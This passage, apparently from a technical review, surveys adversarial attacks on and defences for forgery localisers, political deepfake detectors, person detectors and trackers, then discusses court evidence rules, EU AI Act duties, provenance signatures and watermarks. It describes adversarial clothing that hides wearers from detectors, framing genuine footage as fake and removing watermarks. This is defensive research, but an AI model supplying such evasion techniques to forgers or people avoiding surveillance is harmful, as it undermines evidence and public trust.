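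Training has two stages, neither of which changes the localisation model. In the first, the module learns to make the model's internal features for an attacked forgery match those for the same forgery before the attack. In the second, it learns to restore the map the model produced before the attack, even where that map was wrong, and to leave the maps of unattacked forgeries alone. Using the true maps instead could have taught the module patterns that do not hold on new datasets.

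Peng and colleagues used only FGSM attacks with a budget of 3/255 in training, then tested the module with six attacks on four localisation models. PGD reduced the F1 score of one model, CoDE, to 3.5 per cent of its normal value on average, and the module restored it to 94.7 per cent. With the module, the four models kept between 94.3 and 99.3 per cent of their normal score on unattacked forgeries.

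Some of the results look implausibly good. On the CASIAv1 dataset, all four models did better on forgeries that had been attacked with FGSM and then corrected than on the same forgeries before the attack. CoDE's score, for example, was 0.783 instead of 0.723. FGSM computes its noise from the true map of the altered region, so the noise may hint at where that region is, and a module trained on FGSM could have learned to use that hint. This can't fully explain the module's results, because it also recovered most of the lost performance under an attack that aims for an empty map.

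The attackers in these tests had full access to the localisation model, but they computed their perturbations without the module. An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through the module and the model together, which is straightforward because both are differentiable. The test sets also contain only forged pictures, so the scores don't measure how often the corrected system would mark a region in an authentic photograph, the error that would matter most to the photographer.

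### Political video, attacked from both sides

Cakiroglu and colleagues test against an attacker who knows the whole detector and tries either to hide a fake (*evasion*) or to make real footage look fake (*framing*). The test set, CivicBench, contains 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians, made by eight open generators from the same 1,350 prompts, and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests.

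They describe robustness as a contest between two distances. A clip's *margin*, $\rho(x)$, is how far its score lies on the correct side of the threshold, and an attack's *reach*, $r(x,\varepsilon)$, is the farthest it can move that score with budget $\varepsilon$. A fake stays flagged exactly when

$$\rho(x) \ge r(x,\varepsilon)$$

On CivicBench the reach grows almost in proportion to the budget, so an attack on a clip succeeds at about $\rho(x)/r(x,1)$ brightness levels, the margin divided by the reach at one level. A clip with a margin of 0.6 and a reach of 0.1 per level withstands about six levels. For STREAM, a detector that reads the compressed video stream, the attack succeeds on the median fake at 0.08 of a level, less than the smallest change a file can store. For detectors built on Δ-CLIP, an encoder pretrained on attacked images, the median is between 5.3 and 8.4 levels.

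Their own detector, Tau-Anchor, is meant to improve both distances. To shorten the reach, they start from Δ-CLIP. They then fine-tune the last layers on real and fake clips, with new attacks on each batch. To widen the margin, they add a penalty for attacked fakes that come too close to the threshold.

The table gives results in per cent, except for the AUC. Each threshold is set to allow false alarms on 5 per cent of CivicBench's real clips. "Mavali" is a simple classifier on a robust encoder, tested with two such encoders. "Shahjahan" is the retrained June 2026 design.

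| Detector | AUC, no attack | Fakes caught, no attack | Fakes caught, 2 levels | Fakes caught, 4 levels | Real clips flagged, 2 levels | Real clips flagged, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | 0.781 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| STREAM | 0.714 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Shahjahan | 0.709 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| Mavali (R4) | 0.774 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
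| Mavali (Δ-CLIP) | 0.638 | 18.2 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Tau-Anchor | 0.941 | 77.9 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 14.1 | 22.2 |

Tau-Anchor flagged 8 per cent of the real clips sampled for the attack before they were changed, and framing at two levels added about six percentage points. In an archive of 1,000 such clips, an attacker who altered all of them could raise the number wrongly flagged from about 80 to 140, or to 220 with four levels. Mavali's detector on Δ-CLIP looks safer for real footage, but it misses more than four fifths of the fakes even without an attack. At the threshold set during its training, it wrongly flagged 35.1 per cent of the real clips, compared with 6.4 per cent for Tau-Anchor.

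Tau-Anchor gained robustness with little loss of accuracy. On the general video benchmark, it detected 93.5 per cent of unattacked fakes, about the same as STREAM, while Shahjahan's design detected all of them. Tau-Anchor still detected 93.1 per cent after changes of two levels.

Cakiroglu and colleagues used adaptive attacks. They ran PGD with 100 steps through the entire detector, then tried a stronger gradient method and one that uses only scores. On 196 attacked fakes, the two additional methods found one evasion that PGD had missed. They also looked for hidden gradients in other detectors. Some video detectors read motion vectors, which record how blocks of the picture move between frames, and can appear robust because gradients don't pass through video compression. Attacks that searched using the real compression software still defeated these detectors. Two candidate vectors often fit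 a block almost equally well, and only 5 to 11 per cent of blocks are guaranteed to keep the same vector when pixel values change by one level.

Most of Tau-Anchor's gain comes from known methods. In a smaller comparison, a detector with the same encoder and ordinary adversarial training still flagged 55.1 per cent of fakes at four levels, while Tau-Anchor flagged 59.3 per cent. This suggests that developers should choose a robust encoder and renew the attacks throughout training, as the min-max formula requires, before adding special penalties.

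The designers ran these attacks themselves, and RobustBench shows that attacks by outsiders sometimes lower such scores. Performance also varied with the generator. At two levels, Tau-Anchor caught 99.6 per cent of fakes from SANA-Video and 40.1 per cent from LTX-Video. On a separate collection of official statements and generated imitations, its AUC was only 0.715 without any attack.

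## Trials of defences for object detectors and trackers

Object detectors can tolerate much more filtering than forensic detectors, because a person with a small black square over the chest still looks like a person. A printed patch is also conspicuous and occupies one part of the picture, so many defences try to find it and remove it.

### Finding and removing a patch

Local gradient smoothing (LGS), from 2019, measures how sharply the values of neighbouring pixels differ and suppresses the areas with the largest differences. Other defences slide a small window across the picture and compute its entropy,

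$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in the window with brightness $i$. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0, and a window in which all 256 levels are equally common has 8 bits. Adversarial patterns tend to be busy, so a defence called Jedi looks for high-entropy areas, completes their outline with a neural network and paints them over.

Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to outline patches, and NAPGuard trains one to draw boxes around them. Feature norm clipping (FNC) works inside the detector, without altering the image. Patches tend to produce unusually large feature values there, so FNC caps those values.

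All these methods assume that patches have some telltale property, which an attacker who knows the defence can try to avoid. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most of the image-cleaning defences of the time. *DetectorGuard* (2021) lists LGS among the defences that fail against an adaptive attacker. An attacker can get past LGS by penalising sharp changes in the patch's pattern, which many attackers already do so that the patch survives printing.

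### Robust training and robust backbones

Adversarial training changes the detector rather than the picture. A detector has a *backbone*, a large network that turns the picture into features, and smaller parts that turn the features into boxes. If a patch corrupts the features, the smaller parts receive bad data. A developer can therefore start with a backbone trained on attacked images and then train the whole detector on new attacks.

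Adversarial training usually uses faint perturbations spread over the whole picture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, knew of no version designed to protect object detectors from physical attacks. They tested existing detectors trained with perturbations limited to 4/255.

The backbone's design also affects how easily a detector can be attacked. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack than one-stage detectors. They attribute this partly to smaller *receptive fields*. A feature's receptive field is the part of the picture that can influence it, so a local change reaches fewer features when receptive fields are smaller.

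### What a certified patch defence guarantees

With small receptive fields, a defender can count how much of the evidence a patch can touch. If each feature sees a square $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring features are $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide reaches at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. Take a picture 224 pixels wide, with $r = 33$ and $s = 8$. It has 24 × 24 = 576 features, and a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2 per cent of the picture, reaches at most 64 of them. Suppose each feature votes for a label. The patch can move 64 votes from the right label to a wrong one, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 128. The disadvantage is that no feature sees more than a small piece of the picture, which makes large objects harder to recognise.

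Masking gives a guarantee without this restriction. The defender prepares a set of masks such that any patch of the permitted size lies fully under at least one. For the same picture and patch, masks 64 pixels wide at steps of 33 pixels are enough, with the last one in each direction shifted to fit inside the edge. This gives six positions in each direction, or 36 masks, each covering about 8 per cent of the picture.

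*MRCert* (2026) describes how such masks can detect an attack. The defender classifies the picture and all its masked copies, and raises an alarm if any copy gets a different label from the original. Let $x$ be a clean picture, $x'$ the same picture with a patch, and $M$ the mask that covers the patch. Then

$$x' \odot M = x \odot M$$

because the two pictures differ only under the mask. If every masked copy of $x$ gets the right label, this copy of $x'$ does too. An attacker who makes the classifier mislabel $x'$ therefore creates a disagreement and triggers the alarm. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the patch, so it covers adaptive attacks.

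To recover the right label as well, the defender adds a second mask to the copies that disagree. With 36 masks there are 630 possible pairs, so this can take hundreds of extra runs. *CertMask* (2025) avoids the second round of masking and reports a gain of more than 10 percentage points in certified accuracy on ImageNet for every patch size tested. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the alarm's guarantee to pictures that the classifier gets wrong or whose masked copies disagree even without an attack.

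These recent results concern labels for whole pictures. An object detector is harder to protect because a mask may hide the object itself. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) defends against patches that hide objects by blanking out everything on one side of a line. It does this for many horizontal and vertical lines, runs an ordinary detector on each copy and combines the boxes. The defender can run it without knowing the size of the patch. But it can certify that a particular person will be detected despite a patch of a stated size only if, for every possible position of the patch, the detector finds the person in at least one copy without the patch.

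*ObjectSeeker* reports a loss of about 1 per cent in accuracy on clean pictures. The defence also needs much more computation, because thirty lines in each direction produce 120 masked copies of every frame, which is a lot to process for live video. Its guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, so a patch can still make the detector report objects that aren't there.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that certified defences are limited mainly by having to assume the size and number of patches in advance. Masking a 40 cm print still leaves a person's head and legs for the detector to find, but masking a pattern that covers a shirt and trousers hides most of the person.

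### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues first measured the effect of patch size alone. They pasted square patches onto people in photographs and protected the detector Faster R-CNN with FNC. At the usual patch size, the undefended detector's average precision was 37 per cent, while the protected detector's stayed above 53 per cent, even against adaptive patches, which were made with knowledge of FNC. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide, the protected detector did no better against an adaptive patch than the undefended detector did against an ordinary one. All the patches had 300 × 300 pixels before scaling, so the attacker gained from covering more of the person, not from having more pixels to adjust.

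A pattern on clothing is more realistic than one on a board that large, which people don't normally carry. Zhang and colleagues optimised textures on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, seen from many angles against different backgrounds. They shifted the textures at random while optimising them, because bodies differ and the printed pattern never sits exactly where the model has it. They then printed the textures on cloth and had it made into shirts and trousers.

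Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector returned no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap (IoU) above 0.5 with the true box. One set of clothes targeted the undefended Faster R-CNN, and another targeted the undefended, adversarially trained and FNC-protected versions at once. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

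| Defence | How it works | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint perturbations | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| FNC | Limits feature size | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| LGS | Suppresses sharp changes | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| IDBD | Filters by entropy and sharp changes | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| SAC | Outlines and removes patches | 96.1 | 96.1 |
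| APE | Finds and limits unusual features | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the picture | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| Jedi | Paints over high-entropy areas | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Adversarial training protected the detector very well against clothes designed to fool the undefended version, but clothes designed to fool the adversarially trained version evaded it in 76.6 per cent of frames. Testing only the first set of clothes would have greatly overstated the protection.

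Only adversarial training and FNC were tested against an adaptive attack. The other seven defences failed against clothes designed without using them, so an attacker who targeted one of them might do even better. Every set of clothes succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as against the undefended detector. These two defences probably found no patch to remove, since both were trained to detect a separate object rather than a whole outfit.

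The defences worked best when the wearer was side-on to the camera and less of the pattern was visible. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against every defence. Its success rate varied with distance but stayed above 20 per cent.

The trial had only two wearers, so the exact percentages could change considerably in a larger one. All the rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests about 128 frames, many of them nearly alike. Zhang and colleagues don't report a physical test with ordinary clothes, but the low rate of 5.5 per cent for adversarial training suggests that the people were easy to detect when the pattern didn't work.

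### Defences for single-object trackers

A defence for a tracker has to work on every frame without slowing the tracker down too much. Jia and colleagues made a defence by reversing their own attack, RTAA. Like the attack, the defence treats the tracker's last box as correct in every frame. It then changes each pixel value by up to 5 brightness levels to push the tracker's output towards the correct labels instead of the false ones.

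On the OTB100 videos, the transformer tracker TransT had an average overlap (AUC) of 0.689. The attack lowered this to 0.164, and the defence brought it back up to 0.384. The four other trackers scored between 0.038 and 0.131 under attack and between 0.353 and 0.420 with the defence. On clean videos, the defence slightly improved all five trackers' scores, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the removal of natural camera noise.

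Once the box has drifted, the defence treats the wrong position as correct and may help to keep the tracker there. Jia and colleagues set the strength of the correction by hand for different attacks, which a real defender could not do without knowing the attack. They report no tests against attacks adapted to the defence.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *LRR*, ran the published code of this defence and got much worse results. Precision fell from 91.4 to 72.0 per cent on clean OTB100 videos. Under an attack called CSA, precision was 31.6 per cent with the defence and 47.2 per cent without it. Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and the hand-set strength may explain part of the difference.

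LRR, a defence for visual trackers, rebuilds every pixel of the search region from its neighbours in the current and earlier frames. CLIP, a public image and text encoder, matches a word to the target, and a network uses that word to guide the reconstruction. Under the RTAA attack, LRR raised the precision of SiamRPN++ from 32.7 to 86.9 per cent and that of the transformer tracker ToMP-50 from 61.8 to 90.0 per cent.

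The attack in this test was evidently weaker than the original. In Jia and colleagues' own experiment, RTAA reduced the precision of SiamRPN++ to 3.3 per cent, a tenth of Chen and colleagues' starting figure. Chen and colleagues' main tests also don't include an attack computed through LRR. LRR takes 39 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for 25 frames a second, whereas the reversed attack takes 215 milliseconds.

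Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested an adaptive attack on their defence, AADN, in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*. AADN is a filter network placed in front of the tracker and trained on adversarial examples. It can clean the template (the stored picture of the target), the search region or both. The CSA attack generates its perturbations with a trained network, so Wu and colleagues retrained that network against the tracker and AADN together. The table gives the AUC of SiamRPN++ on OTB100, which is 0.695 without attack or defence.

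| What AADN cleans | No attack, with AADN | CSA, no defence | CSA, with AADN | CSA retrained against AADN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.672 | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Search region | 0.640 | 0.349 | 0.561 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.644 | 0.324 | 0.559 | 0.403 |

When AADN cleaned both the template and the search region, the adaptive attack cancelled about two thirds of its benefit. Its protection of the template held up much better. On VOT2018, another dataset, a tracker with a cleaned search region lost its target more often under the retrained attack than the undefended tracker did under the original attack. Cleaning both inputs lowered the overall score on that dataset by 30 per cent even without an attack.

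CSA is also far weaker than RTAA, which reduced the same tracker's AUC to 0.038, so 0.403 is not the worst case. In a similar test with the query-based IoU Attack, the adapted version did slightly less damage than the original. An attacker could have used the original instead, so that test is poor evidence of robustness.

### Filters for multi-object trackers

Bouzidi and colleagues tried simple filters (random colour changes, added noise and smoothing) on trackers that carry queries from frame to frame. In one set of tests, the filters raised MeMOTR's tracking accuracy (HOTA) from 41.4 to about 63 under the flooding attack, recovering most of the loss. Under the memory attack, they raised it from 41.6 to about 57, and they hardly helped MOTR.

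Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack changes. Flooding depends on fine noise that looks like the texture of an object. When a filter removes the noise, the false tracks disappear and the tracker has room for the real ones again. The memory attack disturbs the features of real objects, so a filter strong enough to remove the disturbance also damages the features the tracker needs.

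### Checking a track over time

A consistency check compares each new box with what the earlier boxes predict. Suppose the predicted width is $\hat w$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the tracker reports a width of $w$. A simple check rejects the box if

$$\frac{|w-\hat w|}{\sigma} > 3$$

If the predicted width is 100 pixels and $\sigma$ is 4, a sudden drop to 30 pixels is 17.5 standard deviations from the prediction and fails the check. But if an attack shrinks the box by 3 per cent per frame, the first step is only 0.75 standard deviations. After 40 frames, or 1.6 seconds at 25 frames a second, the box is also about 30 pixels wide, but every step has passed because each false box shifts the next prediction. An attacker can optimise a pattern to cause this kind of gradual change. FlyTrap's progressive umbrella, for example, makes the box shrink further as the drone approaches.

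A check is harder to fool if it uses information that the pattern doesn't control. When a drone 10 m from a standing person flies 5 m closer, the person's box should double in height. If the box stays the same size, either the person moved away as fast as the drone approached or the tracker is wrong. The drone's motion sensors can measure how far it flew.

An analyst with a recording can run the tracker backwards from the last frame. A correct track should return to the person marked at the start. A perturbation computed for the forward search regions may not keep the tracker on the same false path in reverse, although an attacker who expected this check could optimise for both directions. A system could also raise an alarm when many tracks end at once, as they did when Bouzidi and colleagues altered a single frame. These checks would still miss a small number of plausible identity switches,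 and an adaptive test would be needed to measure how many.

### Adding an infrared camera

A thermal camera may still show a normal human outline when someone's clothes hide them from an ordinary camera, because the printed pattern works through colour and brightness, not heat. Zhang and colleagues did not test a thermal camera against their clothes, so the benefit of adding one can only be estimated. If the infrared detector missed 10 per cent of people without any attack, and its errors were independent of the ordinary camera's, both cameras would miss the wearer in 9.6 per cent of frames, compared with 96.1 per cent for the undefended ordinary camera alone.

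An attacker can try to fool both cameras. The foil patterns in *AdvDyn* that were general or made for cities succeeded in 53 to 80 per cent of city frames. If someone could wear such a pattern with the clothes, and each attack succeeded as often as it did alone, both cameras would miss the wearer in roughly 51 to 77 per cent of frames. This is only a rough estimate, because the rates come from different detectors and scenes.

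Combining a printed pattern with foil is awkward. A thermal camera mainly detects radiation from the outer surface, so the foil has to be on the outside, where it covers part of the pattern. Heating elements under the cloth could avoid this by warming the printed surface from behind.

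## What courts, platforms and regulators ask of these tools

A forensic detector's mistake does harm when someone acts on it, such as a judge who admits a forged recording or an editor who rejects a real one. American federal courts have debated since 2023 whether their rules of evidence are adequate for such mistakes. They have drafted two new rules, but neither was in force in December 2026.

### Two draft rules for American courts

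Rule 707 would cover output that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a forensic detector's score. If an expert witness relies on the score, Rule 702 already requires the judge to check that the expert's methods are reliable. But a party could also present the score through an employee who ran the software without knowing how it works. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Rule 702 does not clearly apply in that case. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability test in both cases.

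The committee revised its draft in May 2026 after mixed public comments. The revised version would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert after all, with other proof allowed only in exceptional circumstances. Under an explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the opposing party can get access to it. The note mentions error rates but not adversarial attacks. A judge could still read "similar circumstances" to include them, because a low error rate on unaltered fakes is weak evidence about an exhibit whose maker had good reason to evade detection.

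Vendors may resist this scrutiny. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that reliability hearings will require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data, which many companies don't want to reveal. Secrecy can also serve a security purpose, as it does for MeVer. Disclosure during a trial could help someone forge later files, though not the one already in evidence. A court could reduce that risk by letting the opposing expert examine the tool under a duty of confidentiality.

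The other draft, Rule 901(c), covers recordings that one side calls fake. Today a party only has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the recording is what the party claims, and a witness who knows the events can usually provide it. Under Rule 901(c), the challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the recording. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Furman explains that a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough to do this, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

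Neither step requires a forensic detector. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports eight kinds of fact that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained compression artefacts, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Some of these are weak evidence against a file that has passed through social media. A challenger might also cite a detector's "fake" verdict, so anyone who can trigger that verdict on a genuine recording could force the other side to meet the higher standard.

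The committee has held back mainly because it has seen so few disputes. Brinsa reports that of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, 45 per cent of those asked, only 15 had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to a criminal charge. Nobody has established that AI produced the recording, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it.

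The committee heard from outside experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Afterwards, Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) said its members appeared split over the deepfake rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the whole project.

### Marking and removal duties

The European Union has put more emphasis on marking synthetic media. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise them as artificial. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial, though the duty is lighter for evident art and satire. People who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes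 are exempt from the disclosure duty. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to supply the technical detail. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for signed metadata and an invisible watermark, along with free tools for the public to check for them. It also called for companies to make the marks withstand cropping, compression and deliberate attempts at removal, and included a commitment to testing. These provisions cover marks and the software that reads them, so they don't make forensic detectors more robust.

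Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to that by requiring "high-risk" systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The high-risk list includes software that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. This could well cover a forensic detector, but that is open to argument because the Commission's original proposal listed deepfake detection by police separately and legislators removed that entry. The requirement will not apply to such systems until 2 December 2027, and it does not cover the detectors that newsrooms and platforms use.

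The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act applies to both authentic and fabricated images, so platforms do not need to determine which kind an image is. The search for copies is the technical weak point. Changing a single bit of a file changes its exact hash, so a platform that looked only for exact matches would miss a copy with slight noise added. Some hashes are designed to tolerate small changes, but Wang's thesis includes attacks on those too.

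| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Requires detection of fakes | Requires marking | Requires testing against attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 707 | Draft | No, but would govern a detector's output as evidence | No | No |
| US Rule 901(c) | Draft | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies | Only through the marks | Yes | No specific test, but marks must be robust |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to police tools from December 2027 | No | No | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate |
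| US Take It Down Act | Applies | No | No | No |

The most specific official advice on attacks is non-binding guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, covers machine learning in general. It lists three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote) and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation. The taxonomy also recommends testing new defences against strong adaptive attacks, but few of the forensic defences described earlier have been tested this way.

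NIST's 2024 report *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* is closer to media forensics. It lists unfamiliar generators, ordinary processing and deliberate evasion among the causes of unreliable detection, and describes detection, watermarks and provenance metadata as partial measures.

### How much a "real" verdict is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures how far a verdict should change someone's mind. For a "real" verdict, it is the share of genuine recordings that get this verdict divided by the share of fakes that do. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings and catches 90 per cent of fakes. Then

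$$\frac{P(\text{"real"} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{"real"} \mid \text{fake})} = \frac{0.95}{0.10} = 9.5$$

A judge who thought a recording equally likely to be genuine or fake should now think it about 90 per cent likely to be genuine.

Carlini and Farid's strongest white-box result cut the share of fakes caught to 0.1 per cent. If an attack does this to every fake, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.95$$

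and the same judge should end up at 49 per cent. The verdict no longer supports anything. (That perturbation would not survive saving, but larger ones did about as much damage.)

Usually only some fakes will have been through an attack. If $a$ is their share, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.10\,(1-a) + 0.999\,a}$$

The ratio falls from 9.5 to 5.0 if one fake in ten is attacked, and to 1.7 if half are. A laboratory can measure every number in this formula except $a$, and records of real attacks are too incomplete to estimate it from. A court should probably assume a higher $a$ for a disputed exhibit than a platform does for its average upload, because the forger can't simply substitute another file.

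A defended detector keeps some value even in the worst case. Tau-Anchor still caught 58.5 per cent of fakes after changes of four brightness levels, at a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms. If every fake had been attacked this way, a real image would be about 2.3 times as likely as a fake to receive a "real" verdict. That verdict would give modest support, roughly enough to move a judge from 50 to 70 per cent confidence that an image is real.

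### When people deny genuine recordings

With the same detector, a "fake" verdict is 0.90/0.05, or 18, times as likely for a forged video as for a genuine one. Suppose an editor has a video of a politician taking a bribe and considers it 90 per cent likely to be genuine. A "fake" verdict should raise the editor's estimate that it is forged from 10 to 67 per cent.

The politician's supporters could produce that verdict by altering the video slightly and circulating the altered copy. In *CivicBench*, changes of one brightness level made one detector flag 91 per cent of real clips as fake. If the detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and 91 per cent of altered genuine clips, the ratio is 0.99, so the verdict is worthless. But an editor who doesn't know about the alteration will assume the ratio is 18 to 1. The politician can then deny that the recording is real and cite the score as independent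 support.

Courts have already heard claims that video evidence was deepfaked, made without any attack on a detector. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a Canadian case, *R. v. Flett*, in which the accused claimed that Snapchat videos of them with a handgun were deepfakes. The court found that the accused had only raised the "spectre of AI". It also relied on testimony that their appearance in the videos matched how they looked when police arrested them. Two other Canadian courts rejected similar claims after looking at the surrounding facts. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the judges' survey that a bare claim would also fail in most US federal courtrooms.

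A claim that a recording is fake would be harder to dismiss if a detector's report supported it. The best response is to run the detector again on the earliest available file, ideally from the device that made the recording, because the person denying the recording can usually alter only later copies. If the earliest file passes and the circulating copy fails, a court has reason to ask who handled the copy. Recompression could also explain the difference, so the result does not prove tampering.

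People can also exploit doubt by telling a jury that no video can be trusted any more, without disputing any particular feature of a file. Furman's report argues that judges can already stop this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in evidence. Editors and platforms have no comparable power over what the public hears.

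A California court has also faced the opposite risk, accepting a fake. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, the plaintiffs submitted videos in which the mouth movements did not match the words, and one showed a person in colour against a black-and-white background. The judge noticed these flaws without a forensic investigation, which better fakes would have required, and dismissed the case. Blakes adds that the court was suspicious of many other exhibits but had no time, money or expertise for such an investigation.

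### Signed records and watermarks

Provenance records help honest people show where a file came from. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program that follows it writes a list of claims about the file, such as which device made it, when it was made and how it was edited. The camera or program adds a cryptographic hash of the content and signs everything with a private key. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash, which will not match if even one pixel value has changed by one level.

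A valid record proves that the content has not changed since the key's holder signed it, but not that the claims are true or that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. Faulty software can also cause false signatures. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a photographer used the multiple-exposure function on a Nikon camera to get a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken.

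Removing a record is much easier than forging one, because anyone can save the picture without it and many platforms strip it automatically. Suppose 20 per cent of genuine news photographs reach an editor with a valid camera signature, but only one fake in a thousand does. A valid signature would then be 200 times as likely on a genuine photograph as on a fake. A genuine photograph would be about 0.8 times as likely as a fake to lack one (0.80/0.999), so a missing signature should hardly count against a picture.

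Signatures are especially useful against false denial. A perturbation that makes a genuine video look fake also changes its hash, so the altered copy no longer matches its signature. The person who made the recording can still produce the signed original.

A watermark is part of the pixels or the sound, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. If software finds a generator's watermark, the content probably came from that generator. If it finds none, the content may be genuine, may come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or may have had its watermark removed. Saberi and colleagues' attacks show how easy removal can be. An attacker who adds a watermark to a genuine photograph can make it look synthetic, much as a forged fingerprint can make an image appear to come from the wrong generator.

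There is also no common watermarking system. Brinsa reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said at the Boston meeting that each company runs its own watermarks, so nobody can check all content in one place. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck is more optimistic, writing in *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) that detection is getting easier because Google and Anthropic now watermark AI-generated text under Article 50. That may be true for people who don't try to hide their use of these services, like the expert witnesses in the article, but a forger can run an open model with the watermark switched off.

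Signatures and watermarks therefore complement each other, since a signature can support a claim that a file is genuine and a watermark can support a claim that it is synthetic. Forensic detectors still have to assess files that carry neither, including most old recordings, footage from cameras that don't sign their files, and genuine photographs that someone edited by hand.

Marking will also change which fakes reach the detectors. Suppose there are 100 fakes, ten of which have been altered to fool the detector. If watermarks expose 60 of the other 90, the detector has to judge only 40 fakes, but the altered share rises from a tenth to a quarter. In the earlier formula, the ratio for a "real" verdict falls from 5.0 to 2.9, although neither the detector nor the attack has changed. Good marking could therefore make robustness more important for the remaining files.

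### Whether to test detectors first or rely on other evidence

One argument for adversarial testing before use is that the ordinary error rate, which a vendor is most likely to publish, does not apply to an attacked file. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a lawyers' group, raises the related question of whether the other side at trial can meaningfully test AI evidence that a judge has admitted if there is no expert to cross-examine. Jurors who hear only a score and an error rate would have no way to know that a change of one brightness level could reverse the result.

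Some companies do such testing even though the law doesn't require it. Brinsa notes that Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, has worked on measuring how much worse detection gets on adversarial inputs. A first test takes little effort with public collections such as RAID, but an adaptive test requires an expert with access to the model.

The people who would rely on other evidence doubt that detection has a future. In N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*, Anderson says she does not believe there will be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images. Norder said that people can no longer tell the newest models' output from authentic media. If they are right, money would be better spent on signatures and on keeping original files than on making detectors robust.

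Anderson's statement is a prediction, and both speakers work on provenance systems for companies that sell or run generators. The theoretical limit on detection partly supports her prediction, but current generators have not made detection impossible. The commercial detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* still did far better than guessing. Marking is also limited because a forger can choose not to use it.

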